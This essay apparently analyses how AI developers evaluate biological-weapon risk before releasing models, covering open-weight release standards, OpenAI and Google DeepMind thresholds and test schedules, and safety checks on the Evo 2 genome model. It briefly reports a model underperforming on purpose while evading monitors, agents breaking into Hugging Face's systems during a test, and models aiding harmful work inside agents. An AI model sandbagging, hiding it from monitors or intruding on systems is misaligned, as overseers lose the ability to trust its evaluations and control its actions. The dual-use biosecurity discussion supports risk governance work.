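The argument for asking the second question is that withholding a model doesn't hinder an attacker who can already download one just as good, but does deprive everyone else of its benefits. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists start-ups, teachers and governments among those who benefit from open models, along with independent researchers, who can examine such models directly. On this view, a developer should be responsible for the danger its release adds, not for the total danger from all open models.

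This works for a single release but fails over a series of them. Suppose each new open model scores 4 points higher on a troubleshooting test than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, and may not be able to distinguish the gain from chance. After five releases, the best open model scores 20 points higher, though nobody has decided to allow that increase. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical.

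The standard of not exceeding existing open models has become much looser since 2025, when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models such as DeepSeek R1. Reflection AI later reported that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent on the text-only questions in VCT-V2. That is close to the 57.7 per cent that SecureBio recorded on VCT-V2 for GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model that OpenAI treats as High. The two results are not strictly comparable, because SecureBio left out questions that the model refused and may have included the image questions. But a developer that only had to meet this standard on such tests could now publish a model that performs about as well on virology questions as one OpenAI will not release without safeguards.

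Two models with similar scores may also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention that one may be easier to retrain or run, or may invent fewer facts. A release that makes an existing level of ability cheaper and more reliable could add risk without raising any score.

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI avoids a moving baseline for the High threshold by measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A model that gives a novice meaningful help compared with those tools meets the definition, however many other models can do the same. This is a sound choice, because otherwise one developer's release could put the next developer's equally capable model below the threshold.

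However, the 2025 revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase, The Decoder reports. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The condition about overall risk is meant to limit this, but it brings back the original difficulty, since each release may seem to add almost nothing to a risk that others have already created.

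The fixed and relative standards gave the same answer for gpt-oss, so the case does not show which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted. They will conflict when a new model is High but no better than the models people can already download, because only the relative standard would permit publication. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues.

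### The biological rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, a year after gpt-oss. The card rates Astra High in biology but not Critical. The High rating is based on four tests, three of which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. Each test's threshold comes from the scores of human experts.

| Test | Score (%) | Score if refusals count as correct (%) | Threshold (%) |
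|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full set | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It passed the tacit knowledge threshold only because of this adjustment, which added 16 of the 60 questions to its score. Counting every refusal as correct is cautious, but it gives only an upper limit on the score. OpenAI could have obtained real answers by running a helpful-only version, as it did for its Critical tests.

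OpenAI still describes the High rating as precautionary and says that laboratory trials may change it. It thinks two of the four tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI has kept the safeguards for High in place without establishing that its models can help a novice make a weapon. A precautionary rule should work this way for a hosted model, because the company can relax the safeguards if better evidence arrives.

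The argument that Astra does not reach Critical is based on four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Three of the tests are new, and all use laboratory data. Astra scored below every threshold, in most cases by a wide margin. On Dyno's virus shell test, for example, it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set those for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

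These results are good evidence that Astra is weak at one part of the work. But OpenAI names the need for creative ideas as another obstacle to a Critical threat, and none of the four tests measures creativity or whether a model could run a whole engineering cycle. Anthropic's exercises with teams of biologists were small, but they came closer to testing what experts can do with a model's help.

Low scores have also become harder to trust. OpenAI found that its monitors mostly failed to notice when it told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide this. It does not claim that Astra deliberately underperformed in the biology tests, only that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour.

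### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was doing so because Astra was approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity and because OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when its Critical levels were still hypothetical.

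The changes since then mainly concern cybersecurity and models that act against instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company wants a structured written argument about risk before it continues any major training run, and is still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that the company has invited four outside groups, including METR, to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

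OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet, and Astra's biological ratings used the existing levels. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee remain, but the November post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so an outsider cannot tell which decisions it must see.

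### What a plan must require before publication

Few developers of open models run tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none.

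A binding plan should require the developer to test a copy of the model that has been retrained to remove refusals and increase biological ability. The plan must also set a minimum level of effort, and OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker's skill and budget are a reasonable starting point. The developer should also test the model with the browsing and scientific tools that people are likely to attach to it.

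The plan then needs a fixed limit on biological ability that applies whatever other developers have published. It can also require a comparison with existing open models, but a model that exceeds the limit should fail whatever the comparison shows. To stop small increases in ability from adding up over successive releases, the comparison should use the best open model available on a set date, which only a regulator should be able to change.

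Inconclusive results should count against publication. OpenAI already gives hosted models a High rating when it cannot rule out High capability, and an error with an open-weight model is much harder to repair. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. If those conditions arise, OpenAI can still act on a hosted model but may be unable to do anything about a published one, so the developer of an open-weight model has to leave a margin in advance for better tools and training methods. It could set this margin by measuring how much the scores of older open models rose in the year or two after their release.

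Someone outside the company should repeat the main tests on the retrained copy and report early enough to influence the decision on whether to publish. The plan should also name the person who approves publication and give a regulator or another outside body the power to delay it. If the model fails, the developer can offer it as a hosted service with safeguards, or publish a weaker model that passes the same tests.

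## When Google DeepMind tests its models during training

OpenAI could plan its tests of gpt-oss around one date, because it could not change the model after publishing the weights. The developer of a hosted model has no such date, because it trains the model in stages, lets employees use it, releases it and then updates it every few months. Dangerous abilities could appear at any of these points. Google DeepMind (2024), which develops Google's Gemini models, promised to run its tests "frequently enough that we have notice" before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company specified the frequency in numbers in 2024, but its current framework does not.

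### What the critical level and the alert threshold set in motion

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model reaches the critical capability level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios, compared with a world without generative AI. This is a fixed baseline like the one OpenAI uses. The framework doesn't include the scenarios or a figure for "severe". It also has no equivalent of Anthropic's CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level, which concern expert work on novel threats.

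| Level | What it marks | What Google DeepMind does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capability level (added in April 2026) | A material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | Adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before outside release |
| Alert threshold | The model, or a successor, may reach the critical level before the next full assessment | Analyses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
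| Critical capability level | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Also writes a safety case for accepting the remaining risk |

Most response plans will add safeguards. But if Google DeepMind decides that a model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but could also remove a warning that is merely inconvenient. Outsiders could not easily tell which had happened, because the Gemini reports do not state the CBRN alert threshold.

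At the critical level, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before outside release. Google DeepMind also recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model. Both requirements are flexible because the company may take into account that other public models are equally capable and less protected. This again raises the problem of the relative standard for open models.

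The safeguards against biological misuse are required only for outside release. Without them, Google DeepMind can still train a model at the critical level and let employees use it. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro came out below the alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the one known CBRN alert. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold, and the company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that the model had not.

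Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. *BioTIER* lists it as having done so, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) records an alert only for cybersecurity. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

The newer model scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and showed no significant change on VCT, so it was not weaker at biology. The standard, however, had changed in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels. It describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm.

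The new threshold may well be better, since a model can answer more questions correctly without making an attack more likely. But when a company changes its model and its threshold at the same time, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the result. Google DeepMind could have avoided this by also judging Gemini 3 Pro against the old threshold and publishing both results.

### How several tests become one decision

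The CBRN verdict on Gemini 3 Pro drew on five kinds of evidence:

- **Multiple-choice questions**, including VCT and LAB-Bench, gave a rough signal. Google DeepMind regards the knowledge they test as necessary for causing harm but not sufficient.
- **Open-ended questions** covered attackers with different skills and resources. The answers were mostly accurate but added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail such people would need.
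- **Expert red-teaming** compared the model's help at each stage of a scenario with a summary of what the internet alone provides. The model mainly saved time.
- **Outside testers** found that it might save time for trained users, but that its usefulness to less trained ones was minimal and sometimes negative.
- **A laboratory trial** with novices gave preliminary results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its description matches the Active Site trial.

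Google DeepMind combined these results in what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision". If the experts cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, the company applies safeguards. This is a sensible default, but the report does not explain how much weight each test carried or which results would have changed the decision.

Gupta and colleagues propose a more explicit method in their July 2026 paper on Amazon's planning study. They compared people who wrote a plan with the model's help against people who had only public tools, and checked whether the model improved plans people had already written. The model provides "material uplift" if at least one of the graders' measures improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested, and be at least 10 per cent of the measure's range.

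Material uplift is one of four conditions, and Gupta and colleagues find overall uplift only if the model meets them all. The results for biology show how much this rule matters:

| Condition | Required | Result for biology | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Improvement in both comparisons | None confirmed | No |
| Expert-level instruction | At least 10% of ratings | 19% | Yes |
| Practical scientific instructions | More than 70% of plans | 96% | Yes |
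| Estimated chance that the plans succeed | Above a level based on past attempts | Below it | No |

The study flagged only radiological weapons because its rule required more than one condition to be met. If one condition had been enough, it would have flagged all four kinds of weapon, including biological. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

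Suppose a developer runs four independent tests, each of which flags a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If one positive result is enough to flag a model, the developer catches 99.8 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 34 per cent of safe ones. If all four must be positive, the developer flags almost no safe models but catches only 41 per cent of dangerous ones. The results of real tests overlap, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

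A single positive result should therefore be enough for an alert, since a false alarm leads only to some further analysis. It should not be enough for the critical level, where a false alarm could keep a useful model off the market, but requiring every test to be positive would miss too much. Expert judgment is defensible at that level if the developer writes down in advance which combinations of results would count. The method of Gupta and colleagues is useful mainly as an example of how to do this. Their study needed 527 participants or teams and dozens of expert graders, so no developer could repeat it every few weeks.

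### What the later Gemini reports say

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a full assessment and again places the model below the CBRN alert threshold, because it still did not provide new or sufficiently detailed instructions for critical stages. The description is more concerning than the one for Gemini 3 Pro, however. Gemini 3 Pro's information was "accurate and occasionally actionable", while Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable information".

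Google DeepMind's next two cards, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026), relied on the February results. The company judged that each new model had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers, and inferred that it was unlikely to have reached a critical level. It retested both models for cybersecurity, where an earlier model had triggered an alert. It also strengthened Gemini 3.6 Flash's CBRN safeguards.

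The inference may be right, but the models had changed a lot in other ways. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 per cent. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the new model excels at coding and at acting as an agent, both of which it would need to do to run biological software. A short test with such software would have been better evidence than arguing from general benchmarks.

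Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, relies on an assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached neither the tracked nor the critical level.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a model card or safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The framework allows the company to skip the full assessment for a small, private release if its governance body accepts the risk. The company has not disclosed whether it did so for Argon.

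### Six ways to schedule a test

A developer can tie its tests to the calendar or to events, and each choice misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss | Google DeepMind's current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | Gains from larger training runs | Gains from tools or better use of an existing model | No stated figure |
| Elapsed time | Small changes that add up | A jump between two dates | A "fixed cadence" of unstated length |
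| Fixed checkpoints in training | Surprises while the developer can still change course | Abilities that an unfinished model cannot yet show | Light tests after each round of later training |
| Before internal use | Dangerous models that never go on sale | Changes after employees start using the model | No such trigger for biological misuse |
| Before release | The abilities of a nearly finished model | Little, but it leaves no time to build safeguards | A full assessment before a new model's first outside release |
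| New tools or further training | New abilities in an existing model | Changes that nobody considers important | A full assessment if the company judges the change material |

In the original version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

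Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind uses judgment instead of figures to decide when to repeat its full assessment. After a round of later training, the company first looks at a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run short biological tests to help decide. The phrase "fixed cadence" comes from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, but neither that card nor the later framework specifies the interval.

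Anthropic's current policy ties new risk analyses to significant gains in capability. The schedule for its overall risk reports does not specify when it must run each biological test.

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind compares each new version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the one released just before it. This rule is worth copying because a model could otherwise improve a little at each update and never trigger a test.

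Google DeepMind requires safeguards before high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research or evade control. It has no matching rule for biology, although a model that employees use for months before release could be stolen during that time. American states have begun to legislate on internal use.

### How low the alert threshold must be

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card explains the "safety buffer" behind the alert threshold. If a model is below the threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Whether this assumption holds depends on how fast models improve and how long the company takes to respond.

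Suppose a developer treats a score of 80 on a biological test as its critical level. Its best model gains 3 points a month. The developer tests every 3 months, takes 1 month to analyse the results and needs 2 months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold and nobody reacts until the next test. Six months then pass before safeguards are ready, and the score rises by 18 points. The alert threshold must therefore be no higher than:

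80 − 3 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 62

With a threshold of 70, a model could score 69 without causing an alert, reach 80 less than four months later and go more than two months without the necessary safeguards. Changing one assumption at a time gives these limits:

| Change to the example | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| The developer tests every month | 68 |
| Safeguards take 6 months | 50 |
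| Scores rise 5 points a month | 50 |
| The test may understate the score by 5.5 points, as VCT could | 56.5 |
| A new model may jump 15 points above the trend | 47 |

A margin that used to be safe soon becomes too small if progress speeds up. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the threshold stays at 62, the developer would have to test about every 18 days. At 6 points a month, no testing schedule would be frequent enough, because the score would rise by 18 points during the three months of analysis and building alone. The developer would have to lower the threshold or build the safeguards in advance.

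A sudden jump in scores is worse. If the best model scores 61 in January and the developer finishes a much larger model in February that would score 85, the new model could be in use for two months before the next scheduled test in April. Only a test triggered by the new model would catch the jump in time, and the developer would then have to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than critical levels. It says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes this buffer inadequate. It also keeps CBRN safeguards on models that have not reached the threshold, which shortens the time it would need to respond. A narrow buffer is safe if tests are frequent and strong safeguards are already in place, but the company has not published the figures needed to check this.

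The formula also simplifies the real decision, because biological risk has no single score and progress on a benchmark slows as models approach the maximum score. A developer can still estimate each delay and assume the fastest plausible rate of progress. This would at least reveal a plan that cannot work, such as testing every six months with an alert threshold only a few points below the critical level.

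### Fixed intervals or judgment

The main argument for relying on judgment is that a fixed rule often requires the wrong test. A full assessment takes up the time of scarce experts, and the developer would learn little from repeating it on a nearly identical model. The amount of computation used in training has also become a poor guide to a model's abilities, since a model can improve through better tools or more time to reason. Experts who know what has changed can focus on the abilities most likely to have improved.

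Fixed intervals let outsiders check whether the developer tested on time. A regulator can see that a test is a month late, but it can hardly prove that a company was wrong to call an improvement immaterial. Setting a safety margin also requires a maximum interval, because without one nobody can calculate how far scores might rise between tests.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels, but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. It also calls the governance section thin. This is fair, since the section refers to clearly defined responsibilities without naming who holds them. Anthropic and OpenAI at least identify who recommends and who decides.

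A better rule would let Google DeepMind use its judgment to test earlier, but never later than a fixed limit. The company could run short biological tests, including tests with scientific software, on every new version. It could repeat the full assessment when scores clearly rise, before it first uses a much larger model internally, and in any case after a set number of months. Under a three-month limit, the February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have expired before Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July.

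## How Evo 2 and other biological AI models are tested

Evo 2 is a biological AI model that takes in DNA sequences and produces more DNA, so it can't be tested with tasks in English, which is mostly how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, built it with Stanford University, the chip company NVIDIA and other partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the model and their safety checks in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a preprint from February 2025. They also published the model's weights, code and training data.

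### What a genome model does

DNA is a long string of chemical letters, called nucleotides, of which there are four kinds. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, using about 9 trillion letters in total. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and can process up to a million letters at once.

Researchers mainly use Evo 2 to judge whether mutations are harmful and to generate DNA. For a mutation, they compare the probability the model gives the normal sequence with the probability it gives the altered one. A large drop suggests that evolution rarely tolerates the change, so the mutation is probably harmful. For generation, they supply the start of a sequence and the model continues it. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* calls this "autocomplete" and tests earlier Evo models on parts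 of well-known microbial genes.

Evaluators cannot use the Virology Capabilities Test on Evo 2 because the model cannot read questions about failed experiments. Refusal tests do not apply either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that refusal training assumes a model can represent a user's intent and decline to help. Evo 2 receives a DNA sequence with no stated purpose, and it continues a sequence from a dangerous organism as it would any other. Evaluators therefore have to measure what Evo 2 can do with sequences, and developers need safeguards other than refusals.

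### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The Evo 2 team's main precaution was to remove the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. The team kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. It wanted to publish a model that could not help anyone design or alter a human virus.

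Brixi and colleagues then checked in three ways that Evo 2 performed poorly on the missing viruses. They first measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of letters and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter that appeared at position i. Perplexity is 1 for a model that is always certain and right, and 4 for a model that always gives all four letters equal probability. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes.

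The team next compared Evo 2's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, and found no correlation. Finally, red-teamers tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, and the output was effectively random.

The mutation check is convincing because, by the same method, Evo 2 was competitive with the best models of its type on bacterial and human proteins. Its poor result on viral proteins therefore reflects a real gap in ability, not an insensitive test. But all three checks used the model as released, and outsiders can train it further, as they can with gpt-oss. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure".

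### Whether further training restores the ability

The developers of the first Evo model had also left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Pannu and colleagues reported in 2024 that other scientists had retrained the model on such viruses within a few weeks, and concluded that the exclusion had done little to reduce real-world risk.

Later studies found that the ability also partly returns in Evo 2. In one, described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers trained the model further on human viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants with a property of concern. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes making such retraining part of the standard test. Evaluators would measure how well the retrained model handles viruses it was not trained on, and how much computation it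 takes to recover the missing knowledge.

That paper also reports that evaluators could predict the effects of viral mutations from Evo 2's internal values without retraining it. The developers, Brixi and colleagues, had found no correlation, but they looked at the probabilities the model produces. The later team used a linear probe, a simple statistical model that learns from labelled examples to read the internal values, so some of the predictive skill may come from the labels. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a program can solve some sequence benchmarks from crude features such as length or the proportions of the four letters. A sound test should train a program on the same labels using only those features, and credit Evo 2 only with the probe's improvement over that program.

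The developers do not appear to have answered these studies in detail. In August 2026, a group that included several of them repeated that the exclusion stops the pretrained model from designing viruses that infect eukaryotes. This claim is compatible with the later findings, which mostly concern retrained copies. The developers could fairly add that the restored skill is modest and mostly prediction. Recognising a worrying variant is much easier than writing a working genome, and nobody has published an AI-designed human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

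Other developers have run into similar limits. ESM3's developers removed sensitive sequences from the protein model's training data, but red-teamers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts. Another group altered a genome model's weights to make ordinary retraining less effective, but attackers who understood the method still recovered some of the ability.

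Exclusion is still worth doing. It prevents casual misuse, and it forces a capable group to find data and spend effort on retraining.

### Sixteen working phage genomes

The clearest evidence of what genome models can do comes from bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They posted a preprint on 17 September 2025, and Science News covered it before peer review in *AI generated its first working genome*. The journal Science published the final version on 6 August 2026.

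King and colleagues started from ΦX174, a harmless, well-studied phage with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. Neither model could reproduce it at first, so the team trained both further on about 15,000 of its relatives. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that the models then generated 700,000 candidate genomes. The team used computer filters to choose the most promising and made 285 of them, of which 16 (5.6 per cent) produced working phages.

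Some of the new phages multiplied faster than ΦX174. One had a genome only about 93 per cent similar to any known genome, which would make it a new species under some guidelines that set the threshold at 95 per cent. A mixture of the designed phages also overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not.

Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer that the phages were not radically new because they rely on the same biology as their natural relatives. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, objected that the team had not compared the models with explicit baselines. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much the models contributed and how much came from the natural template and the filters. This distinction matters a great deal for judging Evo as a scientific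 advance but less for judging misuse, since an attacker would also use templates and filters.

The models could design this kind of phage only after the extra training, which is the most important detail for anyone writing an evaluation plan. An evaluator who had tested only the original versions would have concluded that they lacked this ability. A plan should therefore require evaluators to train the model further on a harmless family of viruses and to test the filters and other software together with the model.

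The experiment also shows why computer scores are not enough. The team made only the designs that looked best, and 269 of the 285 failed. Making a harmful design to test it would be dangerous, so Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend proxy tasks here too in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology).

Phage design could be such a proxy, though an expensive one. By the formula used earlier for laboratory trials, an evaluator would need to test about 380 designs from each of two models to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5.6 to 11.2 per cent. The result still might not apply to human viruses, many of which have larger genomes and more complicated interactions with their hosts.

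### Which capabilities to test first

Pannu and colleagues base their priorities on US policy for dual-use research, which officials and scientists developed for laboratory experiments. For each category of worrying experiment, they give an example of an AI capability that could make such experiments easier. They would first test for capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent able to cause a human pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and diseases that do not spread between people can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting.

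Their 2024 paper had approached the problem from the attacker's side. It took the barriers that a National Academies panel identified in 2018 and asked which AI developments might lower them. These are the entries on viruses and new pathogens, in general terms:

| Aim | Barrier in 2018 | AI development that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-create a known virus | Getting a live virus from synthetic DNA | Language models that troubleshoot experiments, and laboratory robots |
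| Make a virus more dangerous | Complex traits are hard to engineer, and viral genomes tolerate few large changes | Models that predict traits or redesign many parts of a genome together |
| Create a new pathogen | Scientists know little about what makes a genome viable | Models that write complete, working genomes |

When Pannu and colleagues compiled this list, nobody knew whether AI-written viral genomes would work. Within about a year, King and colleagues showed that they could for one small phage, which suggests that developers should review such a list at least annually.

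*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* ranks the risks differently. It gives high priority to laboratory systems that run with little human oversight and to capabilities that weaken safeguards, such as redesigning a protein so that DNA companies' screening no longer recognises it. It rates protein design alone as a moderate risk, and a higher one when the user can also order DNA.

The lists are fairly compatible. Pandemic potential should come first because of the size of the harm, but screening protects against many agents at once, so a model that defeats it could make several other capabilities more dangerous. Deciding what score is too high is harder, because researchers have not agreed on any threshold for a model like Evo 2.

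### How a plan could work in a university

Much of this work happens in universities and research institutes. CAS, a scientific information service, counted 88 documents on using AI to design genomes or parts of them, of which 74 were journal articles and only eight were patents. An academic group may consist of a professor and a few students, with nobody to do the job of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Such groups also gain credit for publishing quickly and openly. One survey found that 61.5 per cent of the leading biological tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

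Developers' existing obligations are weak. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to test their models for safety and security problems before release, but it does not define which capabilities to test for. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University told Zimmer that the Evo team's precautions were commendable "because they don't get any guidance from anywhere". A new policy from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. It prohibits computer-based work only if that work involves an "entity of concern", and Hanke says there is no agreed way to judge whether a newly designed virus is one.

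A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations. Evo 2 used about 2.25 × 10²⁴, more than 20 times that amount, but President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, shortly before the model came out. Evo 1 was one of the two models behind the phage designs, but the rule would not have covered it because its training used only about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A computing threshold could still serve as one trigger for review, but falling below it would be a poor reason to exempt a model.

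A university plan could start with a short form that the lead scientist completes before training. It would ask whether the model generates sequences, whether the training data includes pathogens and whether the group intends to publish the weights. Most groups would not need to do anything else. CAS cites a review of 58 studies that developed genome language models, and most of those models take in a sequence and return a score or a numerical summary.

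However, the form should not exempt every model that cannot write sequences. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that one such model poses substantially lower risk than Evo, even though it was trained on human pathogens. The comparison is probably right, but predicting the traits of a virus is on Pannu and colleagues' list, so a model like this should get at least a brief expert review.

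For the few models that raise concern, a shared testing centre could run tests that a small group cannot. It would hold the sensitive test data, retrain a copy of the model and report its results before the group publishes the weights. The group could still post its paper while it waits. *The time window before biological AI spreads* likewise proposes evaluating models during an embargo period and accounting for what they might gain from additional data.

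Funders could make these duties binding without new legislation by writing them into grant contracts. A funder such as the NIH could withhold the next payment if a group published weights before the centre had reported. The university's biosafety committee, which already reviews laboratory experiments, could check the form. Privately funded groups would escape this rule, so a legislature would have to cover them.

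The Evo 2 team partly did this by working with outside biosecurity experts who had commented on the risks of Evo 1. One of them, Jaspreet Pannu, co-authored the Evo 2 preprint. The collaboration gave the team expertise it would otherwise have lacked, but a co-author cannot also be an independent reviewer.

### When a language model operates the tools

The phage project needed people who could prepare data, train a model, write filters and interpret the results. A language-model agent can take over some of that work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives several examples. CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. On ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks, every agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. One of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini-high, wrote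 instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly.

Adding an agent makes refusal possible again, since the user now states a goal in words. But refusal rates may not reliably indicate how dangerous the system's output is. The review cites SPIKE-Bench, which found that language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk scores of the protein sequences they generated. A model can also give help inside an agent that it would refuse to give as a plain chatbot. Evaluators should therefore examine the finished sequences as well as the conversation, and check whether the agent detects a harmful goal when each step looks routine.

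A language-model developer should be responsible for testing its agent with the strongest public biological tools, using harmless targets such as phages. It has the staff and money to do so, and it can control the agent after release. The academics who publish a genome model cannot anticipate every agent that people will connect to it, and they have no access to a company's unreleased models. The developer should repeat the test when a much better tool appears, even if its own model has not changed. Google DeepMind's current rule, which depends on whether its model has materially changed, would not clearly require this retesting.

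### What the precautions cost research

Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data hinders virologists much more than researchers in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Evo 2 performs poorly at this kind of task by design. Outside virology, a classifier built on Evo 2 matched or beat the best existing methods at classifying mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

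Phages are a harder case because the same techniques could help patients. Doctors already use some phages to treat bacterial infections that antibiotics cannot cure, and the mixture that King and colleagues designed overcame bacterial resistance that natural phages could not. A ban on AI-written viral genomes would block that benefit even though these phages do not pose the danger it is meant to prevent.

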